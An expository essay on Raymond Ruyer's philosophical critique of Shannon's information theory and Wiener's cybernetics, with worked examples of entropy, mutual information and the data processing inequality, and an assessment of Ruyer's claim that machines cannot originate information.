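# Raymond Ruyer's critique of Shannon's theory of information

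## What Shannon measured and what Ruyer objected to

The French philosopher Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) published one of the first critiques of cybernetics, *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, in 1954. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Engineers had recently learned to measure information in telephone and telegraph systems, and Wiener and others were using the same vocabulary to describe living bodies, minds and societies. Ruyer argued that the engineers' measure counts the patterns that travel along a line and leaves out what those patterns mean to the people at either end. He also drew the stronger conclusion that machines can pass information on but cannot originate it.

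### Ruyer and his book

Ruyer came from Plainfaing in the Vosges, studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris and spent most of his career as a professor at Nancy, away from the existentialists and Marxists who then dominated French philosophy. He started out as a mechanist. According to Vaillant's *Raymond Ruyer, l'impatience métaphysique*, his 1930 thesis sketched a renovated mechanism that would explain matter, life and mind in the same terms, so he had himself tried something like the cyberneticians' programme. Within a few years he had given this up for panpsychism, the view that consciousness in some primitive form is the basic stuff of nature. Fruteau de Laclos, in *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer*, describes a slow change of mind that began as soon as Ruyer finished the thesis, and adds that he learned his biology during the war, when he got to know working biologists as a prisoner.

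A revised French edition followed in 1967, in which Ruyer added a last chapter, "The Problems of Cybernetics in 1967", and cut some passages. The book did not appear in English until 2024, when Amélie Berger-Soraruff, Andrew Iliadis, Daniel W. Smith and Ashley Woodward translated it as *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information*. They restored the deleted passages in bold square brackets. Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, calls that choice debatable, since Ruyer probably cut some of this material because he had come to think it misguided. The bracketed passages record Ruyer's views in 1954, which he may no longer have held in 1967.

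### Shannon's measure

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the mathematics in a 1948 paper. It reappeared a year later in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), with an essay by the science administrator Warren Weaver. Shannon's problem was how to reproduce at one place, exactly or approximately, a message that somebody or something has selected at another.

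A telegram illustrates the parts of the model. An information source selects a message, here a string of letters. A transmitter, or encoder, turns the letters into a signal of dots, dashes and spaces. The signal travels through a channel, here the wire, where noise may alter it. A decoder, which Shannon called the "receiver", turns the signal back into letters. These go to the destination, the person or thing the message is for.

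The engineer who builds this system does not know which message the source will select, and has to provide for all of them. What matters for the design is therefore how many messages are possible and how probable each one is. If there are 16 and all are equally likely, four yes-or-no choices suffice to pick one out, and Shannon's measure gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Where some messages are likelier than others, he used a weighted average:

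H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each message, and the sum runs over all of them. Each message contributes p × log₂(1/p), where log₂(1/p) is larger for rarer messages. H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which message the source will produce. Shannon called it the entropy because the formula has the same form as the entropy of statistical physics.

Take a source with four messages, A to D, of unequal probability:

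| Message | Probability | log₂(1/p) | Contribution to H | A suitable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The contributions add up to 1.75 bits. The last column shows what this figure means in practice. Four messages would ordinarily need two binary digits each, but a code that gives the shortest signal to the most common message needs only 1.75 on average, and Shannon proved that no code can use fewer. Morse code works on the same principle, with a single dot for E.

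By Shannon's formula, a string of random letters carries about twice as much information as English prose of the same length. If a machine draws at random from 27 equally likely symbols, the alphabet and a space, each draw carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and ten draws carry about 47.5. Shannon printed a sample of text made this way, which begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Ordinary English is far more predictable, because U nearly always follows Q, for example, and TH is much more common than XP. Shannon estimated that such regularities cut the information in English by roughly half, to about 2.4 bits per letter, or 24 bits for ten letters.

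This result is reasonable given the engineer's purpose, because gibberish is harder to guess and so takes more bits to send. H is a property of the whole source, so it doesn't depend on whether a particular string makes sense. The random source will produce PHILOSOPHY about once in 206 trillion tries, exactly as often as any other ten-symbol string.

### Redundancy and mutual information

The predictable half of English is its redundancy. Redundancy is one minus the ratio of a source's entropy to the greatest entropy it could have with the same symbols. The four-message source above could have an entropy of at most 2 bits, so its redundancy is 1 − 1.75/2, or 12.5 per cent. Shannon and Weaver put the redundancy of English at about 50 per cent, counting only structure that extends over about eight letters. One way Shannon checked this was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to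 restore them. If a reader can restore half the letters, at least half were redundant.

Redundancy is unnecessary on a perfect line, and removing it with a good code could cut the time of ordinary telegraphy by about half. But it is worth the extra time when the line is noisy, because it lets a reader correct a misspelt word.

Noise makes it difficult to equate "entropy" with "information" in the everyday sense. A noisy line makes the received signal less predictable and so raises its entropy, which seems to imply that the noise added information. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called this a semantic trap and resolved it by subtracting the uncertainty that the noise introduced.

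Suppose the line in our example garbles C and D so that they look alike on arrival, while A and B still come through clearly. The garbled signal arrives a quarter of the time and is equally likely to be C or D, which leaves the receiver with 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 0.25 bits, so 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 bits got through. This amount is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. In Shannon's notation it is H(x) − H_y(x), where x is the message, y is the received signal, and H_y(x) is the average uncertainty about x that remains once y is known.

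### The place of meaning

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. In the second paragraph of the paper, he wrote that messages often refer to things, but that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Weaver illustrated this with a choice between two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice between them amounts to one bit. He also compared the theory to a well-mannered telegraph clerk who accepts sad, joyous and embarrassing telegrams without paying attention to their content.

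Weaver distinguished three levels of communication problem. Level A, the technical level, concerns how accurately a system can transmit symbols. Level B, the semantic level, concerns how precisely the symbols convey the sender's intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness level, concerns whether the meaning, once received, changes conduct in the way the sender wanted. Shannon's theorems address only Level A.

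But Weaver also claimed, and this matters for Ruyer, that the theory of Level A is "to a significant degree, also a theory of levels B and C." One of his reasons is sound and modest. Nobody can understand symbols that never arrived, so any limit on transmission also limits understanding. His other reason is closer to a hunch. He suggested that an audience might have a capacity much as a channel does, and that one could add a "semantic receiver" and a source of "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram. He thought it was now possible to develop "a real theory of meaning", but his essay does not contain one. He showed that accurate transmission is necessary for communication but gave no argument that it is sufficient.

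### From telephone lines to minds

Wiener went much further. During the Second World War he had worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft fire, and had developed his own statistical theory of communication. According to Weaver, Shannon cared mainly about the engineering, while Wiener cared more about biology, above all the nervous system.

Several ideas extended the vocabulary of information to living things. One was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth described purposeful movement in animals in the same terms. Another was entropy, which physicists treat as a measure of disorder. Wiener and the physicist Léon Brillouin identified information with its negative, or negentropy. An organism that stays ordered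 while its surroundings become more disordered could then count as a store of information.

Wiener's convention has the opposite sign to Shannon's, which often causes confusion. For Shannon, a thoroughly shuffled source has high entropy and so a lot of information to send, whereas Wiener associates high information with order. The two can be reconciled, because a receiver gains information from a message to the extent that it removes uncertainty, but the same word had come to cover both the unpredictability of a source and the organisation of a body. Ruyer followed Wiener's convention. In a later paper, *La lecture et ses implications* (1966), he wrote that information in the physical sense is the inverse of entropy, but denied that the information a reader gets from a text always follows the same rule.

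Wiener (1950) also applied the scheme to society in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for the general public with chapters on language, law and social policy. Steve Heims, who introduced a later printing, recalls that the first edition attacked forms of organisation in which all orders come from above and none return. In cybernetic terms, these are societies without feedback. The ideas soon reached France, where the physicist Louis de Broglie (1951) reported in *Sens philosophique et portée pratique de la Cybernétique* that cybernetics was in fashion. He thought it might bring new conceptions to physiology, psychology and perhaps sociology.

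### What Ruyer denied

Ruyer denied that a measure of transmitted patterns can serve as an account of what communication is, or of the minds that communicate. He did not accuse Shannon or Wiener of a mathematical error. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, from the philosophy newsletter footnotes2plato, quotes his distinction between "effective cybernetics", which he described as "pure technics stripped of its pretensions", and an "ambitious cybernetics" presented as a general account of life and mind. He objected to the second but had hopes for the first, and thought automatic machines might free human brains from drudgery as engines had begun to free human muscles.

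Ruyer argues that to communicate, in the ordinary sense of the word, is to get another conscious being to grasp a meaning. The pattern on the wire is a means to that end. Shannon's measure applies only to the pattern, so it cannot show whether anyone understood anything.

Ruyer thought that cybernetics had got round this argument by adopting a behaviourist definition of meaning. Behaviourist psychologists, who admitted only observable behaviour as evidence, had taught their colleagues to identify the meaning of a message with the further behaviour it sets off. Behaviour is physical and therefore measurable, so on this definition the theory leaves out no part of meaning. In Weaver's terms, the behaviourist treats Level B as part of Level C. Anyone who accepts this definition will think that it closes Ruyer's gap, but anyone who thinks that understanding a sentence is more than reacting to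 it will agree with him, at least on this point.

Very little of this criticism applies to Shannon, who had already declared meaning to be outside his subject. It applies partly to Weaver, who expected the theory of transmission to grow into a theory of meaning, though Gagnon notes that Weaver also had objections to Wiener's project. It applies fully to Wiener and those who followed him. Gagnon cites Alix Veilhan, who holds that Ruyer was mostly developing his own system rather than engaging with Wiener or Shannon. Gagnon is not sure this charge is entirely fair, but it has some merit, since, as *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* points out, Ruyer used the word "information" from the start in a sense that differs from Shannon's. That difference would be fatal to a refutation of Shannon's theorems, but it does less damage to Ruyer's complaint that other people had switched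 between senses of the word without noticing.

Ruyer was right that the statistics of a channel do not determine what its signals convey. If a line carries only yes or no answers, both equally likely, and a wiring fault swaps them, the mutual information between input and output is still one bit, the most such a line can carry, because each output determines its input. But a person who does not know about the fault will misunderstand every answer.

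The case does not support Ruyer's larger claim that only a conscious being can supply what is missing. A thermostat at the end of the same line would switch the heating on in a warm room and off in a cold one. The signals therefore produce the wrong result even in a receiver that has no mind.

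## Information as a meaningful whole grasped by a reader

Ruyer could answer that the thermostat never learned anything about the room, because all that happened was that a signal arrived and a switch moved. In his view, the word "information" had come to cover both this kind of triggering and something quite different, a living being finding something out. He thought cybernetics was a theory of triggering presented as an explanation of how living beings find things out.

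### Two concepts of information

The behaviourists identified meaning with behaviour. According to Gagnon's *La métaphysique de Raymond Ruyer dans son rapport à la théologie naturelle* (2016), Ruyer agreed with John B. Watson, the American founder of behaviourism, that mind is nothing but behaviour, but he objected that the behaviourists had mistaken functioning for behaviour. A clock functions, because each movement follows from how its maker arranged the parts, whereas an amoeba behaves, because it improvises the means to its ends, including the temporary limbs it pushes out to move and feed.

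In his 1964 book *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique*, Ruyer wrote that the difference between cybernetic and psychological information is "exactly symmetrical" to the difference between functioning and behaviour. Cybernetic information is whatever sets off the next step of a mechanism, and psychological information is what an animal takes in when it behaves. Claparède-Petitpierre (2023), in *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe*, explains the contrast with a tap on the knee and a kick to a dog. The tap always makes the leg jerk in the same way. The kicked dog may run, jump or swim, because it has taken in the kick as a danger to escape. Ruyer called a goal of this kind a theme, a meaning not yet put into words that guides an activity towards a finished form without fixing the steps. His evidence included experiments in which insects that had lost several legs kept walking by immediately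 coordinating the remaining legs in a new way.

These experiments count against the idea that instinct is a fixed series of movements, but less strongly against mechanical explanations in general. A walking machine that tried several gaits and kept whichever carried it forward would also cope with a lost leg. If Ruyer replied that the machine was still only functioning, an observer could no longer see the difference. He needed an argument about what happens inside whoever receives a message, and he gave one in "La lecture et ses implications", a five-page 1966 paper for a congress of French-speaking philosophers.

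### Scanning and reading

The paper starts from the telecommunications engineers' term "reader", which means a device that scans an image or a text cell by cell to send it down a line as a series of signals. Ruyer calls the result a mere tracing. A photograph is also a tracing, even though it records everything at once, because it copies each detail independently of the others.

Human eyes also move over a page, but Ruyer argues that this can only be an auxiliary technique. The eye scans the page and produces a pattern on the retina, and then in the visual area of the brain. If seeing consisted of scanning, an inner eye would have to scan that pattern in turn, and so on without end. So at some point the reader must be immediately aware of the whole set of signs. Ruyer also observes that a telegraph clerk taking down Morse by ear waits for a whole group of signals before interpreting them,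 and that people listening to speech likewise hold on to the words until they can grasp them together.

Elsewhere he calls this awareness self-survey (*survol*), the way a conscious field is present to itself as a whole, with no second observer scanning it. It "knows itself without observing itself", as footnotes2plato quotes him. Gagnon warns that the literal translation, "flying over", can mislead because it suggests a pilot above a landscape, whereas Ruyer means that there is no pilot. Ruyer located the field in the brain and held that destroying its organisation would destroy the seeing, with no separate soul left to look on.

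The regress argument is sound against the inner eye, but it doesn't show that only a conscious field can end the regress. The regress also stops if no stage needs watching, because the pattern in the visual area might just cause something else, such as the reader's saying a word aloud. Ruyer had considered theories of this type, in which nerve fibres converge on a centre or fields of potential in the brain settle into balance. He thought these processes only remixed the signals rather than making them present to a single consciousness, which is what proponents claimed. This is a fair objection to using convergence to explain what it is like to see a page all at once. But it concerns experience, and leaves open whether a device without experience could still recognise words.

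### The postman and the combination lock

Ruyer compares a translation machine to the combination lock of a safe, which opens only if the whole series of letters is right. The machine seems to do what the telegraph clerk does, because it matches groups of neighbouring words with entries in its memory. But he thinks the combination lock does nothing different in kind from a front-door lock. People may say that a front-door lock knows its key, but only as a joke.

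A postman, by contrast, reads "Meurte-et-Moselle" without hesitation, although the writer has left the *h* out of Meurthe-et-Moselle, the department around Nancy. The lock, or the memory of a reading machine, rejects the whole word because it doesn't match a stored one. Ruyer argues that the letters in the machine have no distinct existence within a whole, so the whole can't be used to correct them.

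As a claim about machines this is false, and it was already false in 1966. Redundancy lets a machine repair a message much as it lets a person. The simplest error-correcting code sends each binary digit three times. If noise turns 000 into 010, the decoder takes the majority and restores the 0. Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell, published much more efficient codes in 1950. A machine can correct misspellings in a similar way, because most strings of letters are not words. A program with a list of French departments needs to add only one letter to turn "Meurte-et-Moselle" into Meurthe-et-Moselle, but must delete ten characters to reach Moselle, the department next door. If it picks the name that needs the fewest changes, it corrects a letter by reference to the whole word. In *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* Ruyer goes further and claims that machines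 can use stored information but cannot restore it once it has degraded, although the decoder does restore information in the engineers' sense.

Ruyer could make a better reply by giving up the claim about misspellings and keeping the claim about reading. According to footnotes2plato, he accepted that a machine can amplify a signal without loss, and he could also accept that a machine can repair one. The program restores a pattern without knowing that Meurthe-et-Moselle is a place, and the restored name counts as correct only because somebody wanted a letter to get there.

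This reply is consistent, but it deprives Ruyer of his evidence. The postman's success was supposed to show that he reads and the machine does not. If both get the letter to Nancy, the remaining difference is the postman's awareness of the word, and the example was meant to establish that awareness.

### An anagram and a pack of cards

Other examples in the paper concern disorder. One is an intelligence-test question that asks which of these is not a make of car: ROFD, TROENCI, CAMIS, GERSIN, IATF. Ruyer says he sees Ford in ROFD easily, without any trial and error. (The odd one out is presumably GERSIN, for Singer sewing machines, although a British firm called Singer also made cars.) He can cope with moderate disorder, though not with a thorough shuffling of all the letters in a sentence.

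Ruyer's next example is a pack of cards. Shuffling a new pack increases its disorder. But if the cards lie face up on a table, their order hardly matters, because a viewer can spot each one wherever it lies and put them back in sequence at will. Ruyer concludes that the disorder of the pack was never really disorder in the visual field. Reading can therefore escape, up to a point, what he calls Carnot's principle, the law of physics that disorder tends to increase.

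Four different letters have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so someone who knows only which letters there are has log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits, of uncertainty about their order. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, a number with 68 digits, so the uncertainty is log₂ 52!, or about 225.6 bits. A person looking at the face-up cards has no uncertainty about their order.

Shannon's theory already covers this with conditional entropy, the H_y(x) of the noisy telegraph line. Let x be the order of the pack and y what the viewer sees. When the cards are face down, the viewer learns nothing about their order, so H_y(x) stays at 225.6 bits. When they are face up, H_y(x) falls to zero, so the mutual information between the pack and the view of it is the full 225.6 bits.

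The anagram works in the same way. Only one of the 24 orders of D, F, O and R is a make of car, so a reader who knows the makes has no uncertainty left. A computer can also find it without trial and error. It sorts the letters of every make alphabetically, filing Ford under DFOR, then sorts ROFD the same way and looks up the result. Carnot's principle also holds, because the viewer who sorts the pack burns food and gives off heat, so total entropy rises.

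Ruyer also gives the example of his library, where he can find books easily in his own mess but may be lost for a while after a secretary has tidied the shelves. Here too the uncertainty depends on what a particular person knows. Triclot observes that the meaning of the analogy between information and entropy can depend on whether one interprets probabilities objectively, as features of the world, or subjectively, as expressions of somebody's ignorance. Ruyer's contrast between the disorder of the pack and the order in the viewer's field is largely one between these two readings of the same formula.

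Conditional entropy doesn't measure whether anyone is aware of the cards, since it is the same for a camera wired to a computer as for a person. It also doesn't distinguish tidy orders of the pack from untidy ones. A pack sorted by suit and number is in one of 52! equally probable orders, and only a convention among card players makes that order tidy. But a machine can apply this convention, so only the omission of awareness supports Ruyer's case for a conscious reader.

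### The machine-made poem

Reading can also supply an order that was not there. Ruyer gives the example of a machine-composed poem, which takes on meaning and expressiveness merely because somebody reads it. "The reader is here the true author," he writes. He compares this to looking out of a window, where the viewer turns an assortment of cars, pedestrians and house fronts into a scene that could be described or painted.

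The poem is awkward for any view on which meaning must pass from one mind to another, because only the reader has a mind. Ruyer accepts this and treats the reader as the poem's author. This goes too far, because the machine's words belong to a language, and two people who read the poem separately will agree that a line about a river is about a river. If the reader supplied all of the meaning, nobody could misread the poem. A more accurate account is that the reader supplies an interpretation of the whole, while the words already have meanings that generations of speakers gave them.

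Ruyer thought there were limits to what meaning readers may find. He describes puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of drawings. If the pattern calls for a large square, a small circle is wrong. He also thought science was right to stop reading the heavens as a clock, a lyre, or a home that a divine craftsman had prepared for people.

But Ruyer held that organisms are legible. He points out that biologists speak of functions and abnormalities, and says that an animal with eyes beneath an opaque skin would be as wrong as the small circle. The example is risky, because blind mole-rats have tiny eyes beneath their skin and fur. These eyes form no image, but they detect enough light to set the animal's daily rhythm. A biologist can't decide whether a feature is a mistake just from the look of the whole animal, and has to find out what the feature does.

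### Themes, senders and receivers

Speaking is also creative. On Ruyer's account, a speaker begins with a theme rather than a string of words, and finds sentences for it. His translators describe the theme as "composed of suggestions and possibilities". The listener then has to recover the theme and express it in his own terms. *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* retells an illustration that Ruyer borrowed from H. G. Wells's novel *Men Like Gods*. Visitors to another world all seem to hear an inhabitant explain his work in English, but one understands that he studies the action of fields on electrons, and another that he weighs solid bodies.

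For the receiver, a message is informative to the extent that it was improbable. According to Gagnon, one of Ruyer's main objections to cybernetics is that the same message is simple and probable for the speaker, who already has the idea in mind. Suppose a friend could be in any of 16 towns, all equally likely as far as the listener knows. Her message "I'm in Nancy" then carries 4 bits for him. She already knows where she is, so for her the message had a probability close to 1 and carries almost no information.

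Conditional entropy again accounts for that much, since two people with different knowledge assign different probabilities. But simplicity is more than high probability. A receiver who knows no rule behind the first thousand decimals of pi needs about 3,322 bits to record them, whereas a sender with a formula can generate them all from a few lines. Algorithmic information theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s, measures the information in a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* suggests that this theory may suit Ruyer's idea better than Shannon's does. A theme is like such a program in that it is short and governs something long, but a program fixes every digit, while a theme leaves the wording open.

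### Negentropy and order

Claparède-Petitpierre explains that Wiener had good reason to equate information with negentropy. An animal or a guided missile can pick up information from its surroundings because they are orderly, with regularities it can detect. Ruyer accepted the physics but objected that negentropy is a quantity, while order and meaning are qualities. In most cases, he argued, there is no scale for ranking one system as more ordered than another. footnotes2plato contrasts the repetitive order of a crystal with the order of an organism, whose parts are not interchangeable.

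Simple cases support Ruyer's view. Cooling a library lowers its entropy without improving any of the books. Scrambling the letters of a page before printing it makes the page meaningless but leaves its physical entropy practically unchanged. *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* gives the example of road-menders. Their work follows a conscious plan and results in a gain in information, even though evening out differences in height looks like a move towards equilibrium.

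Negentropy does not measure meaning, but organisation may still be partly measurable. The same article mentions a proposal by Denbigh, who found no fully satisfactory measure of organisation but suggested multiplying the number of connections in a structure by the number of different kinds of part. This product at least takes account of the variety that negentropy ignores, and a person can count parts and connections without grasping any meaning in them.

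### Chapouthier's assessment

Georges Chapouthier has examined these ideas from a biological perspective. He is a neurobiologist at the CNRS, the French national research centre, and also holds a doctorate in philosophy (Bouraoui, 2017, *Interview of Georges Chapouthier*). He agrees with Ruyer about negentropy. According to footnotes2plato, he considers the confusion of negentropy, order and information one of the chief errors of twentieth-century biology, and blames Brillouin in particular.

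But Chapouthier also finds a dualism in Ruyer's way of tying information to the intelligible content that two people exchange. Claparède-Petitpierre likewise sees a renewed Cartesian division in Ruyer, with the cortex in the role that Descartes gave to the soul. Ruyer did divide meaning from the physical world, since he held that two people on the telephone understand each other through a "vertical" dimension beyond space and time, where the idea they share is found. However, he placed consciousness in the brain, and using one word in two senses does not commit anyone to two kinds of substance. The charge of dualism fits the 1954 text best, since *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* notes that Ruyer's revised edition dropped some of the passages that most encouraged a dualist reading.

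Chapouthier credits Ruyer with avoiding a common mistake about heredity, simply ascribing the properties of language to genetic information. On Ruyer's view of reading, a text that nobody can read informs nobody, and he mocked the genetic program as "a book that everyone swears is extremely interesting" although no one could ever read it. The dispute has continued, with the biologist John Maynard Smith defending the claim that genes transmit information and others regarding this as only one possible description among many.

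Ruyer deserves credit for not applying the metaphor of language to genes. But he ends his 1966 paper by applying it to whole organisms, which he calls "sorts of linguistic systems".

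## The argument that machines cannot originate information

If an organism is a kind of text, it is natural to ask where the text came from. Ruyer asked this about every message and thought that cybernetics had left itself without an answer. His argument starts from something that Wiener had admitted:

1. No operation on a message adds information about its source.
2. A machine only performs operations on what people feed into it, so its output never holds more information than its input.
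3. New messages exist, because people say and write things that nobody has said before.
4. If people were only machines, nothing could have supplied these messages.

Ruyer concluded that people are not only machines.

Wiener concedes in *Cybernetics* that "no operation on a message can gain information on the average." He regarded this as the second law of thermodynamics applied to communication. An operation loses information when it merges possibilities that used to be distinct. A weather station that rounds temperatures to the nearest ten degrees, for example, reports both 11 and 14 as 10, and nobody can tell from the report alone which it was. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener describes unstaffed power stations that receive coded orders down a line and translate them into movements of sluices and switches. He says a station can never regain any information it loses in translating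 the orders.

### The telephone and perpetual motion

Ruyer called this the principle of the conservation of information and compared it to the impossibility of perpetual motion. A lever lets a small push lift a heavy weight, but the push has to act over a longer distance, so the lever creates no work. Ruyer held that a computer, similarly, creates no information.

Ruyer's main illustration, which footnotes2plato quotes at length, is the telephone. A receiver cannot start talking by itself, just as a wheel does not start turning because someone has fitted it to an axle. A telephone needs a person to speak into it, as a ship needs coal or oil. Static turning into a message on its way down the line would be like a boat crossing the sea because water molecules happened to keep striking its stern faster than its bow. Ruyer calls both impossible and adds that it would be unwise to rely on such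 fluctuations.

But the comparison supports less than Ruyer wanted. People did not make the coal, and a ship can also cross the sea on the wind. If information is like work, a machine needs an outside supply, but that supply need not come from people. Wiener's power station also sends the dispatcher reports on whether it has carried out an order or been delayed by a fault, and no person enters those reports. The second premise is therefore false of any machine with a sensor, unless "input" includes what the machine picks up from its surroundings.

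"Conservation" is also a misleading name. A litre of petrol can only be burned once, whereas a broadcast can inform a million listeners without any of them getting less. Ruyer knew this, and replied that copying or amplifying a pattern does not increase the information in it. That is correct, but it makes the principle an upper limit, since information about a source can fall but not rise as a message passes along a line.

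### The data processing inequality

The modern form of Wiener's admission is a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I is the mutual information. Suppose X is the toss of a fair coin. One relay reports the result as Y, and a second relay reads Y and reports it as Z. Each relay gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time, at random.

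After one relay, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits of the original bit got through. After two relays the report is wrong if exactly one of them made a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is now about 0.68 bits, and only 0.32 bits got through. Longer chains do worse:

| Relays in a row | Chance that the final report is wrong | Information about the toss |
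|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 24.4% | 0.20 bits |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.01 bits |

The second relay can't recover more than 0.53 bits about the coin, however it processes Y, because the information the first relay lost is no longer in Y. The same limit applies to an error-correcting decoder, which works only because the sender added redundancy to the signal. If the second relay also had direct access to the coin, Z would depend on X other than through Y, and the limit would not apply.

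The theorem limits information about a particular source, not entropy. A machine that tosses a coin ten times produces 10 bits of entropy with no input, so if "information" means entropy, Ruyer's principle is false. It does hold for a machine with no random element, whose output can never have more entropy than its input. Wiener could hardly object to the example, since he used a coin toss to define the unit of information. Ruyer could reasonably object that a row of random heads and tails means nothing, but then he would no longer be talking about the quantity in Wiener's theorem.

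### From quantity to meaning

The argument's main weakness is that it uses "information" in two senses. The first premise is about a quantity, while the new messages in the third premise are new meanings. If "information" refers to the quantity throughout, machines can supply new messages by tossing coins or taking measurements. If it refers to meaning throughout, the theorem does not support the first premise.

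A machine can put out more meaning than it takes in. Suppose a single binary digit determines which of Weaver's two messages it prints, the King James Bible or the word "Yes". The output carries at most one bit of information about the input, but the Bible gives a reader far more meaning than the digit does. Ruyer could answer that people wrote the Bible and stored it in the machine.

That answer is harder to give about a calculation. A computer given the number 8,051 can output its factors, 83 and 97. Since the number determines its factors, they have zero entropy for anyone who knows the number, and the computer has added no Shannon information. Yet a person who knew only the number has learned something, and nobody had to store the answer. Mutual information does not measure the work of drawing conclusions, so a machine can obey the data processing inequality and its owner can still learn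 something new from it.

Wiener is partly to blame for the confusion. He described the human listener as a "terminal machine" with three levels, for sound, meaning and behaviour. He claimed that the levels of meaning and behaviour contain less information than the level of sound, again because of the second law. Someone who thinks that people are machines, and that meaning can only be lost in transmission, needs to explain where the meaning came from. Ruyer's argument therefore has some force against Wiener in particular.

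But Wiener had the beginnings of an answer. He wrote that the listener's apparatus for meaning can draw on the whole of past experience. A speaker's input is then far larger than the last sentence he heard, so he can produce a new sentence without breaking any limit.

Ruyer can repair the argument by changing the first premise to the claim that no mechanism adds meaning to what conscious beings have put into it. The argument then stays on one subject, but the new premise needs a different justification. Ruyer based it on his distinction between framing and framed activity.

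### Framing and framed activity

In a thermostat set to 20 degrees, each step causes the next, and none refers to anybody's comfort. This step-by-step working of a mechanism is framed activity. The framing activity is that of the person who wanted a warm room, chose 20 degrees and arranged the parts accordingly. Blanchard (2016) explains in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme* that a framed mechanism can maintain a norm but cannot survey itself so as to aim at one. It circulates information that something on another level has to bring in. Gagnon summarises a 1958 text in which Ruyer says that a conscious agent has all the possible courses of action before him together and picks a good one according to what he values.

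Blanchard points out that Ruyer's argument goes beyond the commonplace that machines don't build themselves. Even if robots built thermostats, one could still ask what the thermostats were for. Ruyer asked the same about the brain. An organism builds its nervous system before using it, so no brain can have planned the brain. He concluded that the organism's purposes existed before the brain, which is an instrument for extending them into the outside world.

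According to Ruyer, the human speaker, or "I", is neither an absolute origin nor a mere organ of transmission. He holds that even the most modest message needs a "supply", which comes from themes outside space and time rather than from another part of space. *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* quotes him as saying that invention restores information. He thought nature must be something like a crossword whose solution is already in the setter's mind. Gagnon (2016), in *Ruyer, la pensée de l'espace et la métaphore fondatrice de la connaissance*, adds that Ruyer considered unconditional novelty an illusion. An inventor has to explore what can hold together, given the way things are.

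This account weakens the contrast between people and machines. In his review of the translation, Gagnon says that a machine selects among given possibilities and does not invent them. But on Ruyer's own theory, people also find possibilities rather than invent them from nothing. People differ from machines in that they survey the possibilities and care which one they choose. Ruyer also needs a reason why themes can reach a brain and not a circuit. The reason Blanchard reports is that the brain keeps some of the plasticity of embryonic tissue, which can still develop into various organs, and this leaves it open to themes. But plasticity is a matter of degree, and engineers can build circuits that rewire themselves.

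Framing does show something about purposes, since the temperature doesn't matter to a thermostat and its setting is right or wrong only for somebody. But whoever frames a mechanism does not necessarily supply the content of its messages. An engineer who installs a gauge in a river decides that it will report the water's depth, but she doesn't know that it will read three metres tomorrow, and that part of the message comes from the river.

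### Open systems and natural selection

Living things might have a supply of this kind without anyone to frame them. Wiener pointed out that the law of increasing entropy applies to an isolated system as a whole, not to each part of it. His example was Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts the fast molecules of a gas from the slow ones and so seems to create order without doing work. The demon needs information about each molecule, and something physical, such as light, has to carry it, so any count of entropy must include the demon as well as the gas. Random jostling will eventually make the demon too dizzy to sort, but it may work for a long time first. Wiener suggested that enzymes, and even people, might be temporary demons.

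Ruyer accepted the physics of open systems but disputed some of the calculations. Gagnon reports that he broke with the physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard, whom he had followed on almost everything else, over Brillouin's method for calculating what acquiring information physically requires. His more basic reply was that a flow of energy doesn't explain organisation, since negentropy is not meaning. footnotes2plato uses a telephone analogy: expecting an organism to assemble itself out of random fluctuations is like expecting a coherent sentence to form out of static.

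Natural selection is a stronger objection because it doesn't depend on one enormous coincidence. Shannon's random source would almost never produce PHILOSOPHY, but a device that keeps each correct letter and redraws the others would take only about 78 rounds on average. Ruyer could fairly reply that somebody put the word into the device so that it could check each letter against it.

Natural selection can put information into DNA without a sender. Suppose half of all ponds contain an antibiotic. Resistant bacteria take over in those ponds, and ordinary bacteria take over in the others, where resistance is only a disadvantage. After enough generations, a biologist can tell from the bacteria which kind of pond they came from, so their DNA carries one bit of information about their surroundings. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the information comes from the pond.

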